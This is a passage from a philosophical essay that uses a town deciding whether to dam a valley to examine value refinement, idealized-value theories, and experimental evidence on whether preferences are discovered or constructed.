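London and Mohseni study that kind of search. In their model, any option a person considers is a coarse description of many more specific ones. "Build the dam" covers building it at the mouth of the valley or further upstream, with or without a fish ladder. A refinement splits one option into two more specific ones that together cover everything the original did. The person can then choose between the two, where before she could only choose the original option.

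Suppose the town values building the dam at 6. After closer study, it distinguishes two variants, one worth 8 and the other 4. Without the study, it would have been equally likely to end up with either, which is why the 6 was their average. Once the town can tell them apart, it picks the one worth 8, so refining gains 2.

The general version needs two conditions. Call the option A and its current value U₀(A). After refinement the two variants will have values u₁ and u₂, and q will be the probability that doing A would have meant the first variant. The person does not yet know any of these three numbers, but she has expectations about them. London and Mohseni require that

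U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

One condition, called the refinement reflection principle, is that an option's present value equals the value the person expects it to have, on average, after she examines it more carefully. If the town expects a closer look to reveal that the dam is worth 4 on average, it should not value the dam at 6 now. The other condition, refinement uncertainty, is that the person assigns a positive probability to the two variants differing in value.

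Their theorem is that, under these conditions, a person who refines her best current option can expect to do strictly better than one who acts on it at once. The larger of two numbers is at least as great as any weighted average of them, and strictly greater if the numbers differ and both have some weight. Since she thinks the values of the option's two variants may differ, the expected value of the better one is greater than the expected average, which by the reflection principle equals the value she now expects from the unrefined option. Good's theorem in general rules out only an expected loss, but this one guarantees an expected gain, because she can act on any difference between two variants of that option.

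The town can expect to gain even if it expects the option's average value to stay the same, because it will no longer leave the choice between a good dam and a bad one to chance. For a single split, the gain from choosing between the variants is the probability of otherwise getting the worse one multiplied by the difference in value, here ½ × 4 = 2. If the town already had a 90% chance of getting the better variant, the dam would be worth 7.6 before any refinement, and the gain from refining would be only 0.4.

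Refining can also reverse a preference. Suppose leaving the valley alone is worth 5. The dam is still worth 6 on average, but it has equal chances of splitting into variants worth 10 and 6 or of turning out to be worth 4 in every variant. After refining, the town either builds the variant worth 10 or leaves the valley alone. Its expected value is 7.5, which is 1.5 more than if it had built the dam without refining.

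### When to stop refining

So far refinement has been free, but a town that keeps commissioning studies pays for them and goes without electricity in the meantime. London and Mohseni also consider refinements that each cost the same amount. They assume that each refinement has a smaller expected gain than the one before and that the gains eventually shrink to nothing. The best policy is then to keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the cost. If even the first refinement would cost more than its expected gain, the person should act at once.

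With expected gains of 2, 1 and 0.5 and a cost of 0.8 each, the town should refine twice.

| Refinement | Expected gain | Cost | Net gain | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |

The rule depends heavily on the assumption that gains shrink. If three refinements would gain 0.5, 0.5 and 3, a town that followed the rule would never start, although doing all three would leave it 1.6 better off. Thinking about values may well be like this sometimes, with nothing becoming clear for a long time before something does. The town also has to estimate the gains in advance, which is difficult before it knows what distinctions it will find. Most of this thinking should also take much less than ten years. Distinguishing one kind of dam from another may take a few months, so the theorem supports a pause long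 enough to do the thinking and gives no reason for a longer one.

### The arborist and the baker

In London and Mohseni's main illustration, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild and both claim it. They think they can only divide it or fight over it, and that whatever one gains the other loses. When they talk, they learn that the arborist wants the seeds to grow more of these trees and the baker wants the rind for her pastries. If he takes the seeds and she takes the rind, both get what they wanted. What each wants hasn't changed, and each could have explained it earlier if asked.

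London and Mohseni prove a general result about two bargainers who would otherwise split a good evenly. If the two may turn out to care about its parts to different degrees, both can expect to do better once they can divide the parts separately. If each cares only about the part that the other doesn't, both payoffs double. The gain shrinks as their wishes become more alike, and there is none if both want only the same part.

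A similar conversation might help the town. The dam's promoter may want cheap power and not care where it comes from, while his opponent cares about the meadow. Suppose "build" is split into a dam at the mouth of the valley and one upstream, which would also pay for a nature reserve. The lower site might score 7 for prosperity and 1 for wildness, and the upper site 9 for both, which average to the 8 and 5 in the earlier table. The upper site is at least as good as leaving the valley alone on wildness and better on prosperity, so it is the best choice however anyone weighs the two. London and Mohseni prove that a person who thinks such an outcome possible has some chance of finding it, but not that it exists. If it does, the two neighbours may still have what Stevenson calls a disagreement in attitude about how much the meadow matters, but it would no longer affect the decision.

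More information can harm a player in a game because the opponent responds to it. London and Mohseni also prove a result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If one player splits one of her options, the expected total payoff rises above zero in the best equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player would want to change alone. The players have to think the split might reveal something other than pure conflict, so the result does not apply to chess. The proof also assumes that discoveries which favour one side do not tend to hurt the other, which is a lot to assume in a bitter local dispute.

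### How far the theorem reaches

London and Mohseni present their result as a counterpart to the older theorems about information, one that applies to uncertainty about values. But the proof also works when the variants differ for factual reasons. If one dam is worth 8 and the other 4 because the rock at one site is unstable, the calculation is the same, though the town has learned about geology rather than its values. They argue that refining one's values is more than learning facts, since it can help in games where information may do harm. But even there the gain comes from having more specific options to choose from.

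If the town learns that the dam will be worth 8 or 4 depending on the site, but a regional authority picks the site by lot, the dam is still worth 6 on average and the town gains nothing. In the case where leaving the valley alone was worth 5, the town would still gain 0.5 of the 1.5, because it would learn when to give up the dam. The other 1 comes from being able to pick the site. The theorem is of little use to a resident who is trying to decide how much the meadow matters and has no further options to distinguish.

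The theorem also depends heavily on the reflection principle, and London and Mohseni refer to recent criticism of principles of this kind. People who have half decided on the dam may expect that studying it will make them like it more. For them the principle fails, and the theorem no longer applies. It would be reasonable to advise them to correct their present valuation first, but advice about being rational doesn't guarantee that they will be.

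London and Mohseni say they are modelling how a person specifies more precisely the commitments she already endorses, and they set aside experiences that transform what she prefers. Their theorem is therefore not meant to cover the man who grows attached to the valley by walking his dog there. The mathematics does not exclude him, and neither did the formula for option value. He could even satisfy the reflection principle if he thought ten years of walks were as likely to cool him towards the valley as to attach him to it.

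So anyone using the theorem has to judge whether a later valuation refines an old commitment or replaces it. This is easy with the orange, because the baker knew all along that she wanted zest. It is harder with a resident who had never considered a copy of the meadow until the builders offered one, because there may have been no answer until she gave it.

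## Does reflection have a fixed result to find?

The resident who had never considered a copied meadow had no opinion about one, but many philosophers would say there was already a fact about what she valued. On their view, her real values are the ones she would hold if she were fully informed and reasoning well. If they are right, the town can use a delay to find out what its residents really value, even if no value exists apart from the people who hold it. But this works only if a resident would arrive at the same values however she reflected.

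### The fully informed self

A resident who wants the dam for its jobs may learn that it will bring none and stop wanting it. Her later wish seems better than the earlier one, apparently because it is better informed. Loeb (1995) says that such considerations have been central to full-information theories of a person's good. He quotes the American philosopher Peter Railton, who holds that a person's good is whatever they would want themselves to want if they fully and vividly understood themselves and their circumstances and made no errors in reasoning.

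The phrase "want himself to want" allows for the difference between the fully informed self and the actual one. If the resident knew everything about the valley, she might want to spend her afternoons identifying sedges. But she need not want this for her actual self, who can't tell a sedge from a rush. She might only want her actual self to vote against the dam and take up walking.

David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines values more generally as exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He says this raises questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Smith (1989), in the same symposium, proposes a theory of the same kind for moral rightness, and thinks it is best derived in part from a theory of value like Lewis's.

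On these theories, a resident's values are already a fact about her before she reflects, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. According to Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's collected essays, Railton stresses that facts about the actual person determine what her idealized self would want for her. She can therefore be wrong about her own good for years, and waiting may correct her mistake. Railton regards this as a form of realism. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes him as holding that such values consist of natural facts independent of anyone's opinions, though Zhuang doubts that the analysis can achieve all its goals. But the values still depend on what the person would want, so an anti-realist can accept most of the theory without calling it realism.

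In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) calls the anti-realist version idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person because she would value it after some process of idealization, not because the process helps her see a value that was already there. His examples show why the view is appealing. A woman is passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. A man is about to buy a grand piano with money that could save several lives, but he would give the money away if he imagined those lives vividly. Both seem to be making a mistake, and the theory explains how without appealing to moral facts beyond what people would value.

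### The same facts, shown differently

Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire" (Velleman 1988, *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*). He counted a desire as rational if a person would have it after what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which she repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant accepted science and publicly available evidence, along with the principles of logic.

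Velleman objects that people can represent the same facts in many ways, which may move them differently. A resident could read in a report that the dam would drown 4,000 trees, or watch an equally accurate film of the water rising around them. If the film makes her oppose the dam and the figure doesn't, Brandt needs to say which one shows her what is rational to want. Telling her to use the more vivid one doesn't help much, because a film of a poor family's unheated kitchen is vivid too, and might move her to support the dam.

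The result also depends on how much information counts. In *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of this debate, the essayist Gwern reports Loeb's complaint that if only the science of a person's own day counts, her good depends implausibly on when she lives. Two residents with identical dispositions, one in 1950 and one now, would have different goods because ecologists had learned more in between. The natural remedy is to give the idealized self all the information there is, but this causes other problems.

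### Lives that nobody could compare

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. To judge which life is best for her, the informed self has to know what each life is like, and it seems that she can learn some of this only by living that life. On Gwern's reconstruction, Sobel considers two ways the informed self might do this. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, or forget each one before starting the next.

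Suppose a resident has to compare farming in the wild valley with hiring out boats on the lake. If she farms first and remembers it, she will hire out boats knowing what lies under the water, unlike an ordinary boat owner. If she forgets, she knows both lives properly, but the farmer may prefer the farm and the boat owner the lake, and it is unclear whose preference counts. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations the theory removes are part of what shapes our capacity to value things at all.

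Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices that would make us different people, such as the choice between a religious life and a secular one. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, contrasts such choices with choosing an ice cream flavor. Eating licorice instead of peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either.

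Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Gwern collects other replies. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis, suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepts a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa, in another 2006 thesis, argues that a judge could assess a life from facts about it without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Gwern himself thinks Sobel requires the judge never to err, which no moral theory could guarantee.

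These replies make it plausible that an informed self could roughly rank many lives, which may be all the town needs for a vote on one valley. But they do little to settle the hardest comparisons. One commenter on Gwern's essay says that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it concedes that reflection has no result to find in such cases.

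### Whether the informed self has any authority

Rosati also argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. Norlin gives the example of a person who freely points out his friends' faults. His informed self must feel for the friends to understand how much this hurts them. But if the person himself has no empathy, he may care as little about his informed self's wishes as someone who hates chocolate would care about the advice of an imaginary self who loves it. In the town, a promoter who is indifferent to wild places could say the same about a version of himself who had learned to love them.

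Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of her present motivations. A resident who wishes she noticed nature more would then have a reason of her own to listen to a version of herself who does, but the promoter has no such wish. Norlin suggests requiring less information, and thinks Rosati might accept the account if "fully informed" meant knowing everything a person is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues for a related limit, that what an informed self could reasonably want for someone depends on what it could reliably convey to her. This limit fits the town's case, since the town can act only on what its residents can understand by the time they vote.

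The philosopher David Enoch raises a more basic objection, which a reader quotes in the comments on Gwern's essay. People have a reason to keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and they would have no such reason. An anti-realist who thinks that valuing makes things valuable seems to be in that position, and it is hard to see why she should want her valuing corrected first. She can answer that correction often serves something she already cares about, as it did for the organism that wanted to live and was about to eat a poisonous plant. This answer covers mistakes about means, but the informed self was supposed to correct some of her ends too.

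### Choosing how to idealize

Carlsmith's main worry is that there are many ways to idealize a person. He imagines a robot called Clippy whose programmers have written its goal, to maximize paperclips, into a particular slot. They could make Clippy cleverer and check that the slot hadn't changed, but anyone could learn Clippy's values just by reading the slot. People instead have a tangle of habits, feelings and opinions, which the idealizing procedure is supposed to turn into values. So nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it preserved a person's real values, because on this theory those values are whatever the procedure produces.

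He then imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This self's ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and he can't explain to the present Carlsmith why it appeals to him. The imagined self may have seen something precious, or his values may have gone badly wrong. A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her has to decide whether her idealized self should read it. She now thinks of the book as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think it had enlightened her.

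Carlsmith considers three ways of picking out the right procedure and finds problems with each:

- Information alone might settle it. But the theory appeals to people who think that facts can't tell anyone what to want for its own sake, and a complete set of facts is no better placed to do this than a partial one.
- The person's present views about how to reflect might settle it. She may be torn about those as well. It is also unclear why her opinions about method should overrule everything else she cares about, or why they alone should be beyond error.
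- The views she would have after idealization might settle it. This is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. A procedure that endorses itself is also easy to find, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips will be grateful for the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If the standard is what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years, that person can always ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years.

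Carlsmith grants that the various procedures might converge, or at least agree on a lot. For example, few plausible versions of him would want to spend their lives eating bricks. But he concludes that even if the procedures all agree, they can only provide candidate advisers. He thinks a person still has to decide which advisers to trust, and in part creates herself by deciding. A friend of his worried that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith's answer is that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

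This last step seems right about authority, but there is still plenty to learn. If a resident found out that almost every version of herself that had thought longer about the dam regretted it, she could ignore them, but it would be odd not to ask why. What she could learn from them depends on how much they agree.

### Gloor's reflection procedures

*The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, by Lukas Gloor, divides a reflection procedure into the reflection environment, which is the set of options available to the person, and the reflection strategy, which is how she uses them. In Gloor's preferred environment, she lives somewhere comfortable with a superintelligent AI adviser that tries to be neutral about values. She can question philosophers, simulate her younger self meeting the same ideas in another order, or live for a while as someone of another sex or class. At the end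 she specifies her values precisely, and these count as her idealized values. A much more rigid environment would be a sequence of yes-or-no questions that sorted her into a type, like a personality quiz.

Strategies for reflecting on values range from conservative to open-minded. A conservative person protects some opinions from change, which makes them convictions. An open-minded person tries to learn as much as possible before forming any convictions. Someone completely conservative has nothing to gain from reflecting, but nobody can stay completely open-minded and end up with a set of values, because they have to settle on some of those values before they finish reflecting.

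If moral realism were true, the obvious time for a person to settle on her values would be when she knew enough to see the right answer. For anti-realists, Gloor distinguishes two possibilities. The person's idealized values may be "here for me to discover," which requires that open-minded reflection would lead her to one particular result. If they are not, learning more will not be enough to settle her values, and she has to create them by committing herself to some.

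If she doesn't commit, her values may stay under-defined, with no unique answer to what they are. Gloor thinks this can happen to someone who learns a great deal and still feels drawn to nothing in particular. It can also happen to someone who reaches a confident conclusion each time she reflects, but would have been confident of a different one if a few details had changed.

Gloor thinks the truth lies between the two possibilities. People do discover things when they reflect, such as that a view they held has consequences they can't accept, or that they had overlooked an important option. But he thinks that ideas like "doing good impartially" can be made precise in several defensible ways, and that personal factors decide which one appeals to someone. He compares this to athletic fitness. An athlete can be wrong about what makes people fit, but she can't learn from studying fitness whether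 to train for the marathon or the 100 metres. If she already loves distance running, she doesn't have to give it up when she learns that sprinters are fit too.

### When to form a conviction

A toy model shows how much can depend on when a person makes up her mind. A resident who starts out neutral will hear four equally strong arguments about the dam, two for keeping the valley and two for building. She forms a conviction once one side is ahead by a certain number of arguments, and after that nothing changes her mind. The two sides' arguments can come in six possible orders, and she hears all four arguments in each.

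| Lead needed for a conviction | Orders that end with the valley | Orders that end with the dam | Orders that leave her undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If she needs a lead of only one argument, the first one she hears decides her view. If she needs a lead of three, the order makes no difference, but she never reaches a view. No required lead gives her a view that doesn't depend on the order, even though she is fully informed by the end. If three of the four arguments favoured the valley and she needed a lead of two, she would end up favouring the valley in all four possible orders. So the same person can have a fixed result on one question and none on another.

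Gloor has two reasons for thinking that no single time to form convictions is best for everyone. First, even the most open-minded person must make judgment calls before she starts reflecting, such as whether to reflect alone or with others, whether to enhance her own mind, and whose arguments to hear early. If she can be trusted with those decisions, it is unclear why she can't also be trusted to decide now that cruelty to animals is wrong. Second, most people understand the moral questions better than they understand how to design a process of reflection. Someone reflecting might spend centuries in a pleasure simulation, or be persuaded by an argument that exploits a quirk of the human mind. If she doubts she could resist such things, she has a good reason to hold on to a view that matters to her.

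Wei Dai objected in the comments that he doesn't see how forming moral convictions now could be safe, since he is confused about basic matters such as consciousness and may one day have technology that helps him think better. Gloor agrees about consciousness, because most people are confused about it and little depends on deciding soon. But he thinks a person can decide now how far to live for others, because she has to act on some answer in the meantime and future technology is unlikely to make the choice much easier. He uses "conviction" to mean only great confidence that one won't change one's mind, which still leaves room to do so.

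His argument against a universal rule is persuasive, but it doesn't show that all times are equally good for settling. Someone who hasn't yet heard the main arguments would be foolish to settle, and Gloor says that open-minded reflection is clearly right for a person with a poor grasp of the options.

### Running the reflection again

Gloor's account suggests testing this by running the reflection several times with small changes, such as a different order of arguments or a different wording of the adviser's replies. If the result stays the same, the person's idealized values on that question were there to discover; otherwise, they are under-defined, at least under this procedure.

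Variation between runs matters only if it changes the choice. If one run ends with the valley worth 8 to the town and another with it worth 10, the town should keep the valley either way, because the dam is worth only 6 after a delay. Someone also has to decide which changes count as small. The order of two talks seems irrelevant to what a resident really values, leaving out half of the evidence seems relevant, and the egoist novel falls somewhere in between. This is Carlsmith's problem again, but in a milder form, because a person can begin with the changes she considers trivial.

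A result can also be stable for bad reasons. If every run includes ten years of the dam company's advertising, all of them may end in favour of the dam because the advertising worked. The test is therefore better for finding out that a result isn't fixed than for deciding whether a fixed result deserves trust.

### What the delay would reveal

For simplicity, treat the town as one person who will spend the ten years reflecting. Building now is still worth 7 and building later is still worth 6. A run of reflection ends with the valley worth either 10 or 0.

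Suppose every run would end the same way, and the town thinks the two possible results are equally likely. The town then learns as much from one run as it would from a perfectly accurate biologist. Waiting yields 8, and the option value is 2, as in the ordinary case.

Now suppose that half of the possible orders of argument lead to 10 and half to 0, and the town already knows this. When its run ends at 10, it learns which result came up this time, but another run would still be equally likely to end at either number. If the town values the valley at the average over all its possible runs, that value will be 5 both before and after the delay. It will then build for 6, when it should have built at once for 7.

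Between these extremes, suppose that nine runs in ten would end the same way, but the town doesn't know which way. One run is then good evidence about the rest. The chance that a second run would agree with the first is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so the first run is as useful as a biologist's report that is right 82% of the time.

| How the possible runs end | Chance that a second run agrees with the first | Waiting yields | Option value | Gain over building now |
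|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same way | 100% | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Nine in ten the same way | 82% | 7.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Half each way | 50% | 6 | 0 | −1 |

With these payoffs, the delay is worthwhile only if at least about 89% of the runs would end the same way. That is a demanding standard, though it would be lower if the town lost less by waiting. Further runs would help in the middle case, but even a town that could repeat its reflection indefinitely would get 7.5 rather than 8, because it could learn only how the runs divide.

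All this assumes that the town cares about the average over its possible runs. A town whose run has just ended at 10 probably won't, because its residents will love the valley and won't want to flood it just because they might have loved a lake. Their attachment may give them a reason to keep the valley, but when the present council decides whether to wait, it can't treat that attachment as a discovery about what the town valued all along.

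The town can't live through the same ten years twice, and nobody has Gloor's virtual reality. But it could randomly assign residents to several panels and give each panel the same evidence in a different order. If the panels reached much the same view of the valley, the council would have some reason to expect more reflection to reveal something. If the order mattered a great deal, the council would learn that early, after only a few weekends. Psychologists have tried this on much smaller choices and found that people are more sensitive to order than most of them would expect.

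## Experiments on whether choices reveal or create preferences

Whether the order of the evidence would sway the town's panels depends partly on whether residents already have settled preferences about the valley or work them out only when asked. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about which description fits people better, mostly citing experiments with consumer goods and small bets.

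In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences that they don't fully know and discover through experience, especially by seeing the results of their choices. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argue instead that people construct many of their preferences while answering a question, so their answers depend partly on how the question is asked. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the difference with baseball umpires, one of whom calls the pitches as he sees them, while another says they are nothing until he calls them.

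Both views allow that a person's answers will become more consistent with practice. A shopper who has bought the same coffee for years will answer consistently whether she discovered that she liked it or just got used to it. The predictions differ for two people with the same tastes who start from different places, for example because they first saw the coffee at different prices. Plott's hypothesis implies that their choices should converge with experience, but if they are constructing their preferences, their choices may stay different. This is the test of rerunning a reflection, applied to shopping. In effect, Plott's hypothesis is that most of the gaps in people's preferences are what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls uniquely resolvable, meaning there is exactly one way to fill them.

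### Arbitrary prices

The best-known evidence that people construct their preferences comes from experiments that Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published in 2003. They asked students whether they would buy items such as a bottle of wine for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security numbers, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits tended to offer more for the same item, but students with high and low digits alike offered more for a better bottle of wine. People may therefore know how two things compare without knowing what either is worth to them.

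The size of this effect is in doubt. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the experiments, in which people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. They reported in 2014 that the starting price had a much weaker effect.

Even if an arbitrary number moves people at first, a market might correct them. Many people ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and there is some evidence that such anomalies fade as people trade repeatedly. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden give two possible explanations in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* Traders may be learning to act on preferences they had all along, or their preferences may be adjusting to the prices they see (the "shaping hypothesis").

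In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) ran experimental markets that distinguished between these two possibilities. They gave some traders different expectations about prices, and let other groups see price histories that had diverged. Both changed how much individuals would pay and the prevailing market prices, and the effects persisted to varying degrees as people kept trading. These results are evidence against a strong version of Plott's hypothesis, that market experience completely removes the effects of initial differences, but are consistent with a weaker version, that it partly removes them.

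### Practice with and without feedback

The strongest support for discovery comes from experiments in which people make the same kind of choice many times. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with each probability divided by four, as if they had a 25% chance of getting to make the first choice. According to expected utility theory, then, someone who prefers the certain $3,000 should also prefer the 25% chance of $3,000. This pair of preferences is a form of the Allais paradox.

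Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker gave 52 people fifteen pairs of choices with this structure. Half received feedback on their choices, so they could learn from experience as well as from thought, while the other half could learn only from thought. The published raw results, *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)*, allow a simple count.

| Number of people | With feedback (of 26) | Without feedback (of 26) |
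|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent in the first round | 12 | 18 |
| Inconsistent in the last round | 6 | 16 |
| Gave one consistent answer in all of the last five rounds | 12 | 1 |
| Gave one inconsistent answer in all of the last five rounds | 0 | 7 |

Feedback seems to have helped people settle on consistent answers, as Plott would expect. Nine settled on the risky option in both choices and three on the safe one, so they may have been finding out how much risk they individually liked. But the groups were small, and the group with feedback was already more consistent at the start. Watching lotteries pay out may also have changed people's preferences by making them care more about averages.

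The seven people in the bottom row are hard for both views to explain. If their real preferences obey expected utility theory, they made the same mistake five times in a row. If they care about certainty for its own sake, they had no mistake to correct, and the theory is wrong about them. Other experiments have not found that learning reduces violations of the theory. For example, *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* reports no fall when people learned more about the odds they faced.

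Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, instead assumed that people have fixed tastes and measured how fully they discover them. Their 646 online participants spent a budget on "bread", which was always worth 65 points, and on imaginary fruits with hidden values between 50 and 80. Participants saw only a rough guess at each fruit's value until they bought it, and then they saw the true value. They had either 10 or 20 rounds, and their points were converted into real money.

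Only 15.9% of participants with 10 rounds had tried every fruit by the end, compared with 50.2% of those with 20. Most of the others had stopped looking, since 86% of the people with 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last three. Participants who overestimated a fruit usually bought it and found out, but those who underestimated it had no reason to buy it, so by the twentieth round people undervalued the fruits they hadn't tried by about 15 points on average. Between 12% and 33% of participants, depending on how adventurous one assumes them to be, had no reason left to try anything new, although a fruit they had passed over was better than bread.

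The results show that a person's choices can settle down before she knows what she likes. They can't show that real tastes exist before anyone tries anything, because the experimenters chose the values. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) shows mathematically that choices can settle down before people know their tastes. Trying something new means giving up something familiar, so people rationally leave some tastes undiscovered, especially if they are poor, impatient or averse to risk.

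This matters for the town because its residents could wait ten years without discovering much. Someone who expects the valley to bore her won't go there, and her low opinion of it will look like a settled preference. Residents also can't row on the lake until it exists. If people undervalue what they haven't tried, residents might underrate the dam, although they could visit a reservoir elsewhere.

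Settled preferences can also be constructed. *Constructing Stable Preferences* compares a first-time buyer of a baby stroller, who struggles with how much its weight matters, with an experienced buyer whose preferences have consolidated. The experienced buyer's answers vary less, but that doesn't establish that she discovered her preferences rather than constructing them. In *Improving Preference Assessment*, Carlson and Bond (2006) showed people the range of a product's features before asking them to choose. In three studies, the people who had seen the features were less easily swayed by how the choice was framed or which other options were offered. Carlson and Bond think these people had formed valuations on the spot, which then protected them from such influences. If so, people can form a preference in a few minutes and then hold to it as if they had always had it.

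### Liking what one has chosen

Some psychologists claim that choosing is enough to create a preference. The main evidence comes from the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Usually, a person rates a set of objects, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. Typically she rates the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. The standard explanation is that she feels cognitive dissonance, a discomfort at giving up something good or accepting something with faults, and reduces it by thinking better of what she chose and worse of what she rejected. On this account, some residents who voted for the dam after much hesitation would like it more because they had voted for it.

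For about fifty years, psychologists treated the change in ratings after a choice as proof that choosing changes preferences. Then M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the same change would appear even if preferences stayed fixed, because ratings are imprecise and the choice reveals something about preferences that the first ratings missed.

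Suppose a resident rates the river path and the ridge path at 6 out of 10 each. She has always liked one of them at 7 and the other at 5, but her first ratings were careless. When she chooses a path to walk, she picks the one she likes better 80% of the time. Later she rates both paths again, this time accurately. The chosen path then averages 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, and the rejected one averages 5.4. A psychologist would record a gap of 1.2 points after the choice, although her preferences had not changed.

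Researchers can detect this by having people rate everything twice before they choose. The choice can't have affected those ratings, but the resident's would still differ by 1.2, because her later choice identifies the path she liked better all along. Chen and Risen ran two studies of this kind, and their participants showed a gap between ratings made before the choice. If people who choose between their two ratings show a gap of 1.8 and people who choose afterwards show 1.2, choosing can have caused only the remaining 0.6.

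Researchers then ran many experiments with corrections of this kind. Izuma and Murayama's 2013 review put the remaining effect at d = 0.26, where d is the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found d = 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that journals had inflated the figure by preferring positive results. So choosing seems to change preferences a little. Researchers using the original design had also been measuring a good deal of preference discovery by accident, since its flaw arises only when a choice reveals an existing preference.

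An effect of this size probably matters most when a person is nearly indifferent, because the usual experiment asks people to choose between things they rated about equally. A resident who was torn about the dam might come to favor it after voting for it, but these experiments give little reason to think that someone who loves the valley would.

Choosing may also leave preferences unchanged for some kinds of option. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, tested what they call the mere choice effect, in which a choice that gives the chooser no information still makes the chosen option more attractive. Earlier experimenters had looked for this effect by picking a holiday destination or face at random and deceiving people into believing they had chosen it themselves. They found that people then liked it more.

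Alós-Ferrer and Granic used lotteries so that participants would make real choices with real money. In one case, lottery A paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Half of the participants chose between A and a copy with only a 27% chance of the larger prize, so nearly everyone took A. The other half chose between A and a better lottery, so nearly everyone rejected A. Neither group learned anything about its own taste for risk. Then everyone chose between A and a third lottery, which paid £3.70 with a probability of 38% and £1.70 otherwise.

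The experiment used eight such lotteries. Alós-Ferrer and Granic excluded 132 people who had picked an obviously worse lottery at least once and compared the remaining 586. People who had earlier chosen the A lotteries chose them over the third lottery 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and people who had earlier rejected them did so 6.02 times. The sample was a little short of the planned 650, but a difference of 0.03 is too small to suggest that a larger sample would have found an effect.

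They conclude that economists needn't worry about the mere choice effect, at least for decisions about risk, and suspect that people's answers about imaginary holidays are noisy and easy to sway. Another possibility is that a lottery leaves a person little to make up her mind about, because she can see the odds and prizes and already knows that she wants more money. When a holiday destination is described only by its name, she has to work out most of her preference herself. A resident asked about a valley she has never thought about seems to be in a position more like that of the person choosing a holiday.

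### Moral judgments

Few of these experiments involve values. The closest evidence on how order affects moral judgments comes from a 2012 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman compared professional philosophers with other people on pairs of moral cases. Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing one death. The order of the cases in a pair affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a follow-up published in 2015, asking philosophers to take their time and reflect did not remove the effect.

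The effect of order on principles is the most troubling result for anyone who hopes to learn from reflection. It suggests that a philosopher whose judgment had shifted for an irrelevant reason sometimes then adopted a principle that justified it. A resident could do the same after a week of talks about the dam, and would then have arguments for a view she held because of the order of the talks. But these are differences between group averages, so most philosophers might have given the same answer in either order, with large effects only among those who found the cases hard.

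Some people would rather not answer hard moral questions. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney that both needed. One group of 62 people could choose a patient or say that they would flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to choose a patient.

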